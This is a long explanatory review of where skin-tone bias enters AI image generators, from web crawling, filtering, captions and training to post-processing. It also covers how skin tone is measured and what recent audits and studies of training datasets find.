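# Sources of skin-tone bias in AI image generation: training data, captions, filtering and post-processing

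## How an image generator is built and where skin tone can shift

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies train these generators on hundreds of millions of images, mostly from the web, each paired with text. A generated picture of a person shows a skin tone whether or not the prompt mentions one, and researchers who audit these pictures have repeatedly found a narrow or lopsided range of skin tones.

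The cause of skin-tone bias is harder to establish than the pattern, because about a dozen stages separate the source web page from the finished picture, and several rely on models that other companies built for other purposes. Any stage might introduce a skin-tone skew, meaning a difference between the skin tones in its output and those in its input or in a stated reference population.

### From a web page to a training example

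Suppose a wedding photographer in Leicester posts a portrait of a brown-skinned bride. The image's alt text, the short text that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, is "Bride laughing, June 2019". A crawler copies the image and its alt text as a pair. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) gives a fairly full account of what happens next in one current generator.

The Lens pipeline first filters out broken files, small images, unsafe images, watermarks, blur and near-duplicates. It also removes pictures that score below 3 on an aesthetic scorer (a model that predicts how pleasing people would find an image) and pictures whose average brightness is too low or too high. About 800 million images remain. At least two of these rules could change the mix of skin tones, although none refers to skin. The brightness rule averages over the whole frame, so a close-up of a dark-skinned face against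 a dark wall is closer to the lower cut-off than the same shot of a pale face. An aesthetic scorer may also reproduce its human raters' preferences about faces.

Filters vary a good deal in strictness. The Microsoft Mage Team (2026), in *Mage-Flow*, kept about 1.3 billion of roughly 10 billion pairs and raised the minimum aesthetic score from 4.5 in the first training stage to 6.5 in the last. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a similar tightening across stages. The images a model trains on last, at the highest resolution, are therefore also the most heavily selected.

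Many pipelines also check whether the text fits the picture. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image, another recent generator, uses CLIP or its relative SigLIP for this check. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a text. The researchers trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training pushed the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N false pairings further apart. After training, the angle between their vectors indicates how well any picture and sentence match.

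CLIP filtering keeps only the image-caption pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The Leicester portrait passes only if CLIP places it close enough to the word "bride", which depends on the brides in the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP. The researchers gathered those pairs with search terms drawn mostly from English Wikipedia. The filter can therefore introduce a skew from CLIP's training data even though the generator is never trained on that data.

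The Lens team considered web captions often short and sometimes wrong, so it then replaced them with new ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, averaging 109 words. The instruction to GPT-4.1 covers objects, colour, texture, posture, background and famous faces, but not skin, so the bride's new caption may or may not record her skin tone. Captions link words to pictures during training. If they mention brown skin but not pale skin, the word "bride" without a skin tone will mostly appear with pictures of pale brides.

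### Training, compression and sampling

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. The training program takes an image, adds a known amount of random noise, and has a neural network predict the noise from the spoiled image and the caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

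$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction of it, $z_t$ the (compressed) image at noise level $t$, and $\tau(y)$ the caption $y$ after a text encoder has turned it into vectors. Lens and Mage-Flow use flow matching, a newer variant in which the network learns the direction from noise to image, but the difference matters little here.

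The formula contains no term for skin tone. A network that learned the task perfectly would reproduce the mixture of training pictures that goes with a caption. If nine in ten training brides have light skin, nine in ten generated brides would too, even with every stage working as intended. Real networks can depart from this mixture. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that this network often makes the output more skewed than the training data, an effect called amplification.

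Compression is useful because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody can see, and training on all of them takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues cite 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics card for the strongest models of the time. To reduce this, they first trained a separate pair of networks. An encoder shrinks each image to a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. The diffusion model works only on latents. In Mage-Flow, a 1024 × 1024 colour image of about 3.1 million values becomes a latent of about 524,000 values.

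The decoded image should look the same as the original, but it isn't identical and may have small colour errors. Smith and colleagues call this step a bottleneck that may discard specific skin tones if they are rare in the encoder's training data. They argue this from how compression works and don't measure it. If such an error exists, it could be widespread, because Lens uses the encoder and decoder of FLUX.2, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs, and the Mage team trained its own encoder and decoder to match FLUX.2's latents.

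Preference tuning follows this main training. In Lens, the model produces 24 images for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini marks each image against a checklist, and further training shifts the model towards images with higher marks. Mage-Flow's marking scheme for aesthetic prompts includes lighting, colour harmony and texture. A scorer that gave lighter faces slightly better marks would shift the model towards lighter faces, even if the training images were balanced.

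When a user types "a bride" into Lens, a language model first rewrites the request into a longer prompt. One example in its instructions turns a woman standing on a street into a young woman with long dark hair and a beige trench coat, without specifying her skin tone. A rewriter could also specify it. The text encoder then converts the prompt into vectors. Earlier systems often used CLIP's text encoder for this, while Lens and Mage-Flow use general language models. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with 20 steps in Lens. A setting called the guidance weight controls how strongly the prompt influences each step. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

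Post-processing can change a finished image further, for example by enlarging it (upscaling), repairing a face or editing it on request. Editing models go through their own training. Mage-Flow's editor starts from the base generator and learns from sets of three: a source image, an instruction and a target image. Three copies of a vision-language model vote on whether each target follows the instruction and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. They would reject a target that slightly lightened the face only if they detected the change.

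### Three kinds of skew

Complaints about skin tone in generated images run together three problems that can have different causes.

*Default skew* concerns who appears when the prompt doesn't specify a person's appearance. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". A face classifier labelled over 96% of the people white. Almost any stage up to sampling could contribute: the supply of images, the filters, captions that don't mention light skin, preference tuning, and the rewriter. The decoder is an unlikely cause because, although it might lighten every face a little, it doesn't determine who is depicted.

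*Role skew* ties skin tones to occupations, traits or settings. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which an early version of Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to over 80% of "inmates". A stage can produce such a link only if it has access to both the role and the person, as training images, captions, text encoders, rewriters and preference scorers do. A decoder that receives only the latent might respond to a prison uniform in the picture, but it can't respond to the word "inmate".

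*Rendering skew* is a failure to reproduce a skin tone that the user specified or photographed. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) requested six named skin tones from three open models, and human annotators found the right tone in only 56% to 61% of the images. Captions and text encoders are plausible causes, since the model may never have learned what "tan skin" refers to, and so are compression and every later step. Learned associations also play a part. One of the models, FLUX.1-dev, produced pale skin in 24.5% of the images that called for it, but in 33 of 40 when the prompt also mentioned things like snow or night. Rendering skew overlaps with role skew here, and a better decoder wouldn't fix this failure.

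For photographs, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that editing models lightened the skin in 72% to 75% of Indian and Black source portraits, against 44% of White ones. Part of the effect is probably a general brightening of faces, since many White portraits were lightened too. The gap between the groups needs a more specific explanation, and the editing model is the obvious place to look for one.

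Other researchers make similar divisions under different names. Smith and colleagues distinguish representation, stereotyping and fidelity bias, and Wan and colleagues separate "default generation" from "occupational association".

### Skin tone, race and ethnicity

Skin tone is a physical property that can be measured as a colour, though with some difficulty. Race is a social category whose boundaries differ between countries and periods, and ethnicity refers to cultural and ancestral identity. Skin tone can vary widely within an ethnicity and overlap between ethnicities. Lu also distinguishes true skin tone from apparent skin tone, which is the colour in the picture after the effects of lighting and the camera. A generated person has no true skin tone to check against, so audits of generated faces can at best estimate the skin tone the picture implies.

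Images of people classified as the same race can differ in skin tone, so counting people by race misses some differences between generators. In Balestri's audit, both generators produced almost exclusively people classified as white, yet for the prompt "a person" the Google model's skin tones were on average more than 1.6 steps darker on the ten-step Monk scale. Make-up may explain some of this difference, since Balestri noticed that the women, who made up most of the people in the Google images, often wore blush. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports differences among images that its classifier labelled Black. Their average lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

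Much of the evidence nevertheless measures race or gender. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 32 studied gender, and their skin-tone category includes papers that had classified race. Convenience explains much of this, since ready-made classifiers output race labels and the US census counts race, not skin tone. The race labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Mucher and colleagues measured 0.786 between two human raters, 0.715 on average between the humans and the classifier, and only 0.463 for the Hispanic category.

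Mixing the variables can also make a comparison less precise. Wan and colleagues compare the 80% of "inmates" with dark skin to a US prison population in which, by their account, people of colour make up less than half. This sets a skin-tone count against a race count. Their conclusion probably holds, because many people of colour have light or medium skin and the true share of dark-skinned prisoners should be even lower, but the size of the gap is unknown. Findings about race are a decent guide to whether skin tone shifts, but they don't give a good estimate of how much. Findings about gender are weaker evidence still and show little more than that a stage can distort who appears.

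### Skewed compared with what

Skew has to be measured against a reference population. Mucher and colleagues compared their three generators with US census shares by race, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census at 0.452, against 0.310 for Flux Schnell and 0.312 for Imagen. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones of the three, so a user looking for a range of skin tones might still prefer it. Part of its distance came from a large number of Asian faces, and the researchers note that a worldwide reference would include far more Asian faces than the US census does.

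Whether a model under-represents dark skin depends on the benchmark. Suppose that dark skin appears in 10% of a model's training portraits, in 6% of its output, and in 25% of the population of the country where it is sold. The output is 19 points below the population share. The training data already accounted for 15 of those points, and the other 4 arose later, which is amplification. In a country where 3% of people have dark skin, the same output over-represents them. If the target is instead an equal share for each of the ten steps of the Monk scale, and the four darkest steps count as dark, the output should be 40% dark skin. That figure depends on where the scale's designer drew the steps.

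The right reference depends on the question. Comparing the output with the training data shows whether the model added any bias. Smith and colleagues cite an example about gender, in which "engineer" yielded about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training set. Using population shares or equal shares as the reference requires a judgment about what the output should look like, which measurement can't settle. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and leave open whether a generator should reproduce that figure. Editing is simpler because the source photograph is the reference unless the user requests a change of skin tone.

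## Measuring skin tone, and what current generators produce

To compare a generator's output with any reference population, researchers need a skin-tone label for every picture. They either match the skin by eye to a scale of colour swatches or apply a formula to the pixels.

### Scales and formulas

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published the older of the two common scales in 1975 to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. People of type I, for example, always burn and never tan. According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), the scale began with four types, and types V and VI were added later to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say it still distinguishes light skins better than dark ones. A picture also doesn't show how easily a person burns, so an image audit that reports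 Fitzpatrick types has usually just matched colours to six reference swatches.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale for judging skin colour by eye. Its ten swatches run from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ten is a compromise, because charts with many more shades, such as the 36-shade von Luschan chart, are tiring to use and have neighbouring shades that are hard to tell apart.

The main formula for measuring skin tone is the individual typology angle (ITA), which uses two coordinates of the CIELAB colour space. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue to yellow.

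$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

For a lighter patch of skin with L* = 70 and b* = 16, the fraction is 20/16 = 1.25 and the ITA is 51°. A darker patch with L* = 38 and the same b* gives −12/16 = −0.75 and an ITA of −37°. Dermatologists commonly call skin between 41° and 55° light and skin below −30° dark, so the first patch is classed as light and the second as dark.

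But the angle is sensitive to lighting. If a shadow lowers the lighter patch to L* = 60, its ITA drops to 32°, which counts as intermediate. A warm filter that raises b* from 16 to 24 without changing L* moves the lighter patch from 51° to 40° and the darker one from −37° to −27°, so light skin measures as darker and dark skin as lighter. A generator that tends to produce golden light could therefore appear to produce a narrower range of skin tones than it does.

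ITA also leaves out a*, the green-to-red coordinate. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) reject ITA in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, partly for this reason and partly because its designers had Caucasian skin in mind. They report L* and a hue angle, computed from a* and b*, that shows how red or yellow the skin is.

### From a picture to a label

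Automatic audits of thousands of images typically find the face, mask out everything except skin, reduce the remaining pixels to one colour and match that colour to a swatch. Each step can introduce errors. Balestri's audit of Google's and OpenAI's generators used a fairly careful version of this procedure.

Balestri's program corrects the colours before it looks for a face. It evens out the contrast in lightness, blends the result half and half with the original, and then estimates the colour of the light from the brightest pixels in the background. This assumes that those pixels are white, so if they show a cream wall, the correction will push the skin towards blue. An earlier audit, *DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023), used a model to estimate the light and the underlying colour of the face separately, then computed the ITA and chose the closest Monk step. Neither method can fully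 separate skin colour from lighting, because dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light can produce the same pixels.

The face detector, which runs next, found a face in all 3,200 of Balestri's photorealistic portraits. Schumann and colleagues warn that in messier collections, a detector that works less well on some skin tones will leave people with those tones unlabeled and therefore uncounted.

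For the mask, Balestri's program places 468 landmarks on the face, cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extends the area up the forehead. The mask still includes any blush on the cheeks. Wilson et al. and Mucher et al. instead used networks trained on celebrity photographs to recognise skin. Darker and yellower skin is scarce in those photographs, so the networks may outline dark skin less accurately. Wilson et al. also discarded any image in which the network found skin on less than 10% of the area, so an image could be dropped from the audit because the network missed skin.

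A clustering algorithm then sorts the masked pixels into four groups of similar colour. Balestri's program selects groups, starting with the largest, until they cover at least 36% of the skin, then averages their colours. This excludes small highlights and deep creases, but it doesn't help much when half the face is in shadow, because the shadow can then be the largest group.

The last step, assigning each face to the nearest swatch, can distort the whole distribution because the Monk swatches aren't evenly spaced in colour. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *INFELM* that steps 5 and 6 cover most of the range when a program measures distance in red-green-blue values, so this rule puts far too many faces there. On a set of synthetic portraits labelled by people, a pixel-matching method of this kind reached a precision of 0.36, even though an error of one step counted as correct.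 Their own classifier reached 0.90, but it had an advantage because it was trained on other images from the same collection. Balestri measured distance in CIELAB, which is closer to human vision and should reduce the problem, but may not remove it.

### How far people and programs agree

Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, tested human labelling with 1,515 photographs of 19 people whose skin tones span the Monk scale. Monk supplied the reference labels. Five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled every photograph. Within each country, the annotators' intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured, was between 0.86 and 0.94. The median label from all 25 annotators fell within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

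These are good results, but they depend on the wide range of skin tones in the test. If all the faces were between steps 2 and 5, as many generated faces are, the same one-step disagreements would produce a much lower correlation. The annotators' location also mattered. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly placed one woman's skin tone between steps 3 and 5, while those in the United States placed it between 5 and 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, while most projects use three annotators.

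Individual, untrained people do much worse. For *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) recruited 60 volunteers through posters in Munich and gave them photographs from the same collection. The volunteers were off by 1.46 steps on average and chose the exact step about a quarter of the time. Lu tried to build a dataset with fine-grained scales, including Monk's, and required four of six annotators to choose the same label. Fewer than 30% of the images passed, so Lu switched to six plainly named tones. This result is compatible with the high correlations above, because two annotators can rank faces in nearly the same order and still rarely pick the same step.

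Among automatic methods, general vision-language models now do better than pixel formulas. In Maurya and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.93 steps on average, better than the best of the 60 volunteers. On Lu's images, which have deliberately varied lighting, the ITA formula picked the right tone out of six 25% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Five open vision-language models reached 40% to 49%, and tended to label medium skin tones as lighter than they were. A model that Lu trained for the task reached 74% on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 31% on a set of dermatology photographs with somewhat different categories. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a large set of everyday photographs with Monk labels, still describes the task as unsolved.

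An audit can tolerate a lot of random error because averaging reduces it. If single labels are off by about a step in either direction, the average of 400 is still accurate to about a tenth of a step. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that are all in the same direction, such as those caused by a generator's usual lighting or a labeller that tends to rate skin too light. Differences of a few tenths of a step between two generators therefore don't mean much, even when they are statistically significant.

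### Default skin tones

Balestri's audit is the most direct recent test of default skew. It generated 400 images for each of four prompts that didn't mention appearance, with each of two models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on January 28, 2026. A race classifier labelled over 96% of the people white, but the skin-tone measurements were less uniform.

| Prompt | Mean Monk step, GPT Image | Mean Monk step, Gemini | Fitzpatrick I–II, GPT Image | Fitzpatrick I–II, Gemini |
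|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 4.16 | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| a person | 3.52 | 5.14 | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| an individual | 3.85 | 4.46 | 90.1% | 51.3% |
| someone | 3.42 | 4.49 | 93.0% | 69.2% |

GPT Image produced very light skin for every prompt, with no one in types V or VI. Gemini's default skin tone depended heavily on the prompt. For "a person", over half its images were type III and another 17.5% were type IV, although the classifier labelled nearly everyone Gemini produced as white. Types V and VI were also rare in Gemini's images, making up 6.3% for "an individual" and 1% or less for the other prompts.

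Balestri's race labels and colour measurements also conflict in places. The classifier labelled 38 of GPT Image's people Black, yet only about four of all 1,600 were as dark as type IV, so at least 34 of those 38 must have measured as type III or lighter. GPT Image may give Black people very light skin, the colour correction may have lightened them, or the classifier may have been wrong about their race. The published totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

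Gemini's figure for "a person" also calls for some caution. The Monk steps for that prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.61, so almost all the images are at or next to step 5, one of the two steps to which Jin and colleagues found too many faces were assigned.

### Skin tone by income, occupation and place

Maurya and colleagues designed their audit to isolate one kind of role skew, the link between skin tone and wealth. For each of 210 occupations, they asked for ID-style portraits of a worker, such as an accountant, "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Each request had a looser version and a stricter one that also specified no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. Three commercial generators produced 2,515 usable portraits, which GPT-5 mini labelled on the Monk scale.

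If steps 1 to 5 count as light, 96.4% of the high-income portraits showed light skin, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. Every high-income portrait from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed light skin. On average, skin in the low-income portraits was darker than in the high-income ones by 1.54 steps for Gemini, 1.61 for GPT-5 Image Mini and 0.79 for xAI's Grok 2 Image.

Each occupation appears in both conditions, so the choice of jobs can't explain the gap, and a gap of a step and a half is too large to be random labelling error. A systematic error is harder to exclude, because GPT-5 mini is given the whole portrait and might label the same skin as darker above a worn collar. Maurya and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini only on photographs of real people. The stricter prompts removed some of the visual differences, and the gap shrank only slightly, to 1.43 steps for Gemini and 1.52 for GPT-5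 Image Mini. This makes it less likely that labelling error explains the whole gap, though the prompts didn't control clothing.

The direction of the income effect is therefore fairly secure, but the absolute scores can't be compared with those from other audits. With GPT-5 mini as the rater, Gemini's high-income portraits averaged 2.9 and its low-income ones 4.4. Balestri's pixel method gave 5.1 for the same generator's unspecified "person". Compared directly, these scores would make Gemini's default person darker-skinned than its low-income one. The prompts differ, but the measuring methods probably explain a good part of the discrepancy.

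In the list of social labels in *GLEaN* (2026), darker skin goes with crime and migration more than with low pay. The paper gives one Monk step per label: 5 for doctors; 6 for lawyers, judges, bankers, janitors and farmers; 8 for felons, inmates and gang members; and 9 for convicts and deportees. A single value per label doesn't show how much individual images vary. Differences of one step are within the usual labelling error, but the four-step gap between doctors and convicts is larger than that.

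Mucher and colleagues' audit is broader, covering 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 images per prompt from each of three generators. They chose these categories because US courts and agencies already accept them as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. Compared with census data on race rather than skin tone, all three generators under-represented Black people, Imagen 4 Fast most of all. Imagen 4 Fast matched or exceeded the census share of Black people only for prompts where that share was 5% or less, such as the surname Chen.

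Their separate measurements of skin tone, as L*, bear more directly on role skew. Among people whom the classifier labelled Black, occupation prompts tended to produce lighter skin than surname or place prompts, most noticeably in Flux Schnell. Mentioning a job therefore seems to lighten Black people's skin even when it doesn't change their race. Within the occupations, however, there was no statistically significant association between lighter skin and higher earnings. This doesn't contradict Maurya and colleagues, who put the income into the prompt and let race vary. A generator could respond strongly to the words "low income" but hardly at all to the difference between a nursing assistant's salary and a manager's, or it could express wealth mainly by changing the race of the people it depicts. Neither audit distinguishes between these possibilities.

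Mucher and colleagues also found that darker faces resembled one another more than lighter ones did. In Imagen's output, faces with L* below 40 had an average similarity of 0.41 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.18 for those with L* between 40 and 55. Only 40 of about 15,000 images were in the darker group, so its similarity figure is uncertain, but the small count also shows how rarely the images included skin this dark.

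### Requested skin tones

A generator that defaults to light skin might still produce dark skin when a user asks for it, so Lu tested rendering skew with prompts that named the skin tone. The prompts covered six tones, from pale to dark, and varied hairstyle, clothing, lighting and setting. Lu generated 200 images per model for each tone, and human annotators labelled them by the same rule as the dataset. The three models had similar overall accuracy, 56% to 61%, but made quite different errors. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) often produced brown skin for "dark" prompts and deeper tones than requested for "light" prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 confused the middle tones. FLUX.1-dev was worst at the light end, and including braided hair in the prompt tended to darken the skin even when the only tone mentioned was pale.

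These results don't fit a general failure to produce dark skin, because one of the three models errs mainly toward darker tones. SDXL's errors were also smaller than the others', with an average squared error of 0.60 steps against 1.00 and 1.12, so its higher accuracy isn't just luck near the boundaries between tones.

Jin and colleagues report a much higher failure rate. They ran 246 prompts through nine models and checked whether the people in the images matched the description. On average, the gender was wrong in 3% of images and the skin tone in 67%. DALL-E 3 had the lowest skin-tone error rate, at 49%. The gap between gender and skin tone is probably exaggerated. Their example prompts ask for "a black CEO" or "an Asian firefighter", which describe race or ethnicity, but the check compares the result with one of five bands of skin tone. It could therefore wrongly count an Asian firefighter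 with tan skin as an error. Lu's prompts named a skin tone, so the error rate of about 40% from that study is a better estimate of rendering skew.

In the same nine-model audit, Jin and colleagues scored how far each model's skin tones departed from an equal share for each band, from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everyone in a single band). The average was 0.59, and no model came near the 0.2 threshold they consider fair. Their prompts range from "a doctor" to "a thief", so the score combines a model's default skew with skew tied to particular roles.

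### Darker averages, narrower ranges

Wilson and colleagues' results don't fit the simple pattern that the audits so far might suggest, in which generators make people too light. They compared three successive versions of Stable Diffusion on 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, ethnic groups, homelessness and a criminal record. Each prompt specified a front-facing photograph in daylight, and each model produced 50 images per prompt. For comparison, they also used a prompt that specified only "a person".

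| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L*, stigmatised identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Mean L*, no identity named | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Mean L*, ethnic identities only | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Standard deviation of L* | 10.9 | 11.1 | 8.2 |

Skin became darker with each version. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as a growing association between stigma and dark skin, but the unspecified person in their comparison prompt darkened by nearly the same amount. In SDXL, the two averages are less than one point of L* apart. Most of the change therefore looks like a shift in the models' default skin tone. People with disabilities were slightly lighter in SDXL than the unspecified person, at 61.0. The comparison average comes from only 50 images per model, so small differences from it are uncertain.

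Role skew does appear in particular groups. L* for Black or African American people fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL, much more than the general drop. For "working class or poor", it fell from 61.2 in version 1.5 to 38.1 in SDXL. This second result comes from a single prompt, but it agrees with Maurya and colleagues' findings on newer commercial models.

SDXL's narrower range of skin tones matters at least as much as its darker average, because a model can move its average away from light skin and still offer users less variety. The spread of L*, which measures lightness, was about a quarter smaller in SDXL than in version 1.5. It was also smaller than in three collections of photographs of real faces, even though those collections contain too few dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues computed ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look, between each image and the average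 for its prompt. For the unspecified person, ΔE fell from 8.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in SDXL, and people generally find skin tones less than 5 apart very similar.

Stable Diffusion's history also shows why results about "bias" in general are a poor guide to skin tone. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) examined 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They concluded that general-purpose models were becoming less biased, while those tuned for artistic styles were more biased. Their prompts asked for 100 random objects, with three images of each, and their scores measured whether unrequested objects appeared, whether requested ones were missing, and whether the same extras kept recurring. They also deleted words such as "black", "white" and "brown" from the image descriptions. The study covers none of the three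 kinds of skin-tone skew, so the trend it found is not evidence that the representation of skin tones has improved.

### Why an output audit can't identify a cause

An audit based only on prompts and finished images can't determine which part of the system caused a skin-tone bias, however many images it includes and however well it measures them. Suppose 5% of the doctors a generator depicts have dark skin. The share may also have been 5% in the training photographs, or it may have been 15% there and fallen to 5% after preference tuning. A prompt rewriter that often adds "fair-skinned" could produce the same result.

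It is hard to identify what changed a model's skin tones by comparing its versions, because developers change several things at once. Between versions 1.5 and 2.1, Stable Diffusion received a new text encoder and a different filter for explicit images. SDXL then added a second text encoder, a retrained image encoder and decoder, a much larger network, and information about image size and cropping during training. Any of these, or a change in the training images, might have darkened the generated skin tones or narrowed their range. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on a few examples of stigmatised groups because training images of them are scarce. This is plausible for rare identities, but it doesn't obviously explain why images of people whose identity the prompt didn't specify changed as well.

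Other explanations in these audits are also untested. Jin and colleagues attribute the high error rate for skin tone to captions that describe it wrongly or not at all, but they didn't examine the captions. They also found more skewed skin tones in two versions of RealisticVision, a model tuned for photorealism, than in the Stable Diffusion models it came from (0.80 against about 0.50 on their scale). This comparison is closer to a causal test because the models share most of their history. But Openjourney, another descendant of Stable Diffusion, scored 0.44, so the effect of further tuning varies, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the new images, their captions and the training settings.

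Lu trained SDXL for 800 more steps on images with accurate skin-tone captions, after which it rendered the requested tone in 64.8% of cases, up from 61.1%. This small gain suggests that training data can influence rendering skew. Because both the images and the captions were new, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether the images or captions in SDXL's original training data caused the original errors.

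## Who appears in web training data, and whom CLIP filtering removes

The skin tones an image generator produces may depend on who appears in its training images. For most open image generators, these images come largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how two widely used families of datasets, LAION and DataComp, draw on it. A program searches the archived pages for images with alt text, saves each image's address and text, and then downloads the images that are still online. The LAION team removed very short texts and very small or very large images, while the DataComp team removed duplicates and ran classifiers to catch sexual or abusive material. After these steps, DataComp's pool, called CommonPool, held 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and the pool for LAION-5B held about 50 billion.

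A person enters such a pool only if someone photographs them, publishes the picture on a page that Common Crawl copies, and writes alt text for it. Many pictures lack alt text. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had none, and they note that site owners often write alt text to rank better in search engines. They also sorted a sample of CommonPool by type of website, and the most common sources included online shops, image hosts, technology sites, personal blogs and education sites. Many of the people pictured are therefore probably models, customers or bloggers, and there's no reason to expect them to match any country's population.

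The language of captions further narrows who appears in the data. LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, concentrates on English captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) counted images that showed at least one person and had a country's name in the caption. The United States came first with about 603,000, followed by India with 602,000, France with 469,000 and China with 422,000. France has about a twentieth of India's population but had more than three-quarters as many pictures. African, South American and Southeast Asian countries had few pictures relative to their populations. The American figure is probably much too low, because people writing alt text for American websites have little reason to mention the country.

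India's high count is a reason not to infer skin tone directly from geography, because a crawl can over-represent rich and English-speaking countries and still contain many brown-skinned people.

### Skin tones in labelled samples

Direct counts of skin tone in crawled data are rare. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) reports one for Conceptual Captions (CC3M), an early crawl of 3.3 million images with alt text. A detector located people in a sample of the images, and the researchers discarded anything that wasn't a photograph of a single person. Three crowd workers then chose a Fitzpatrick type for each of the remaining 35,347 people, seeing only a cropped picture so that the setting wouldn't influence them. Type II accounted for 47.1% of the people, and types IV, V and VI together for 17.5%.

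The individual types aren't very reliable. All three workers chose the same type for only 27.1% of the people, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.24 out of 1. When Garcia and colleagues merged the types into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), agreement rose to 0.59. The workers were mostly American, and only 14.3% put their own skin in types IV to VI, but this may not have affected the labels much. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), which reports similar labels for the older COCO dataset, found no systematic difference between the labels of workers from different demographic groups. Schumann and colleagues did find differences between countries, but on the finer Monk scale.

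COCO is a curated dataset of everyday photographs with captions that people wrote for it. Garcia and colleagues conclude that CC3M, which was crawled from the web, is less balanced than COCO. In CC3M, 79.7% of the people had lighter skin and 15.7% had darker skin, a gap of 64 points. (The darker share is slightly below the 17.5% above because the merged labels have their own majority vote.) In COCO, the figures were 61% and 8.1%, a gap of 52.9 points.

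COCO's figures for lighter and darker skin add up to only 69.1%, so nearly a third of the people had neither label. Among those who had one, 11.7% had darker skin in COCO and 16.5% in CC3M, so the crawled dataset, CC3M, is more balanced by this measure. The percentage-point gap between lighter and darker skin looks smaller in COCO mainly because so many people there are unlabelled. These counts show that both datasets contain few people with darker skin, but not that crawling the web produces lighter skin tones than curation does.

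Lighting affects every skin-tone label based on a photograph. *Skin Tone in the Wild* warns that a person at step 10 of the Monk scale can look like step 3 under intense light. This matters less for tracing a generator's skew than for claims about who is present in the data, because the network learns from the colours in the picture, whatever the person looks like in daylight.

### The people in LAION-400M

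Girrbach and colleagues labelled a far larger collection, LAION-400M, by perceived race or ethnicity rather than skin tone. LAION-400M matters because early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of its successor, LAION-5B, which the LAION team built in much the same way.

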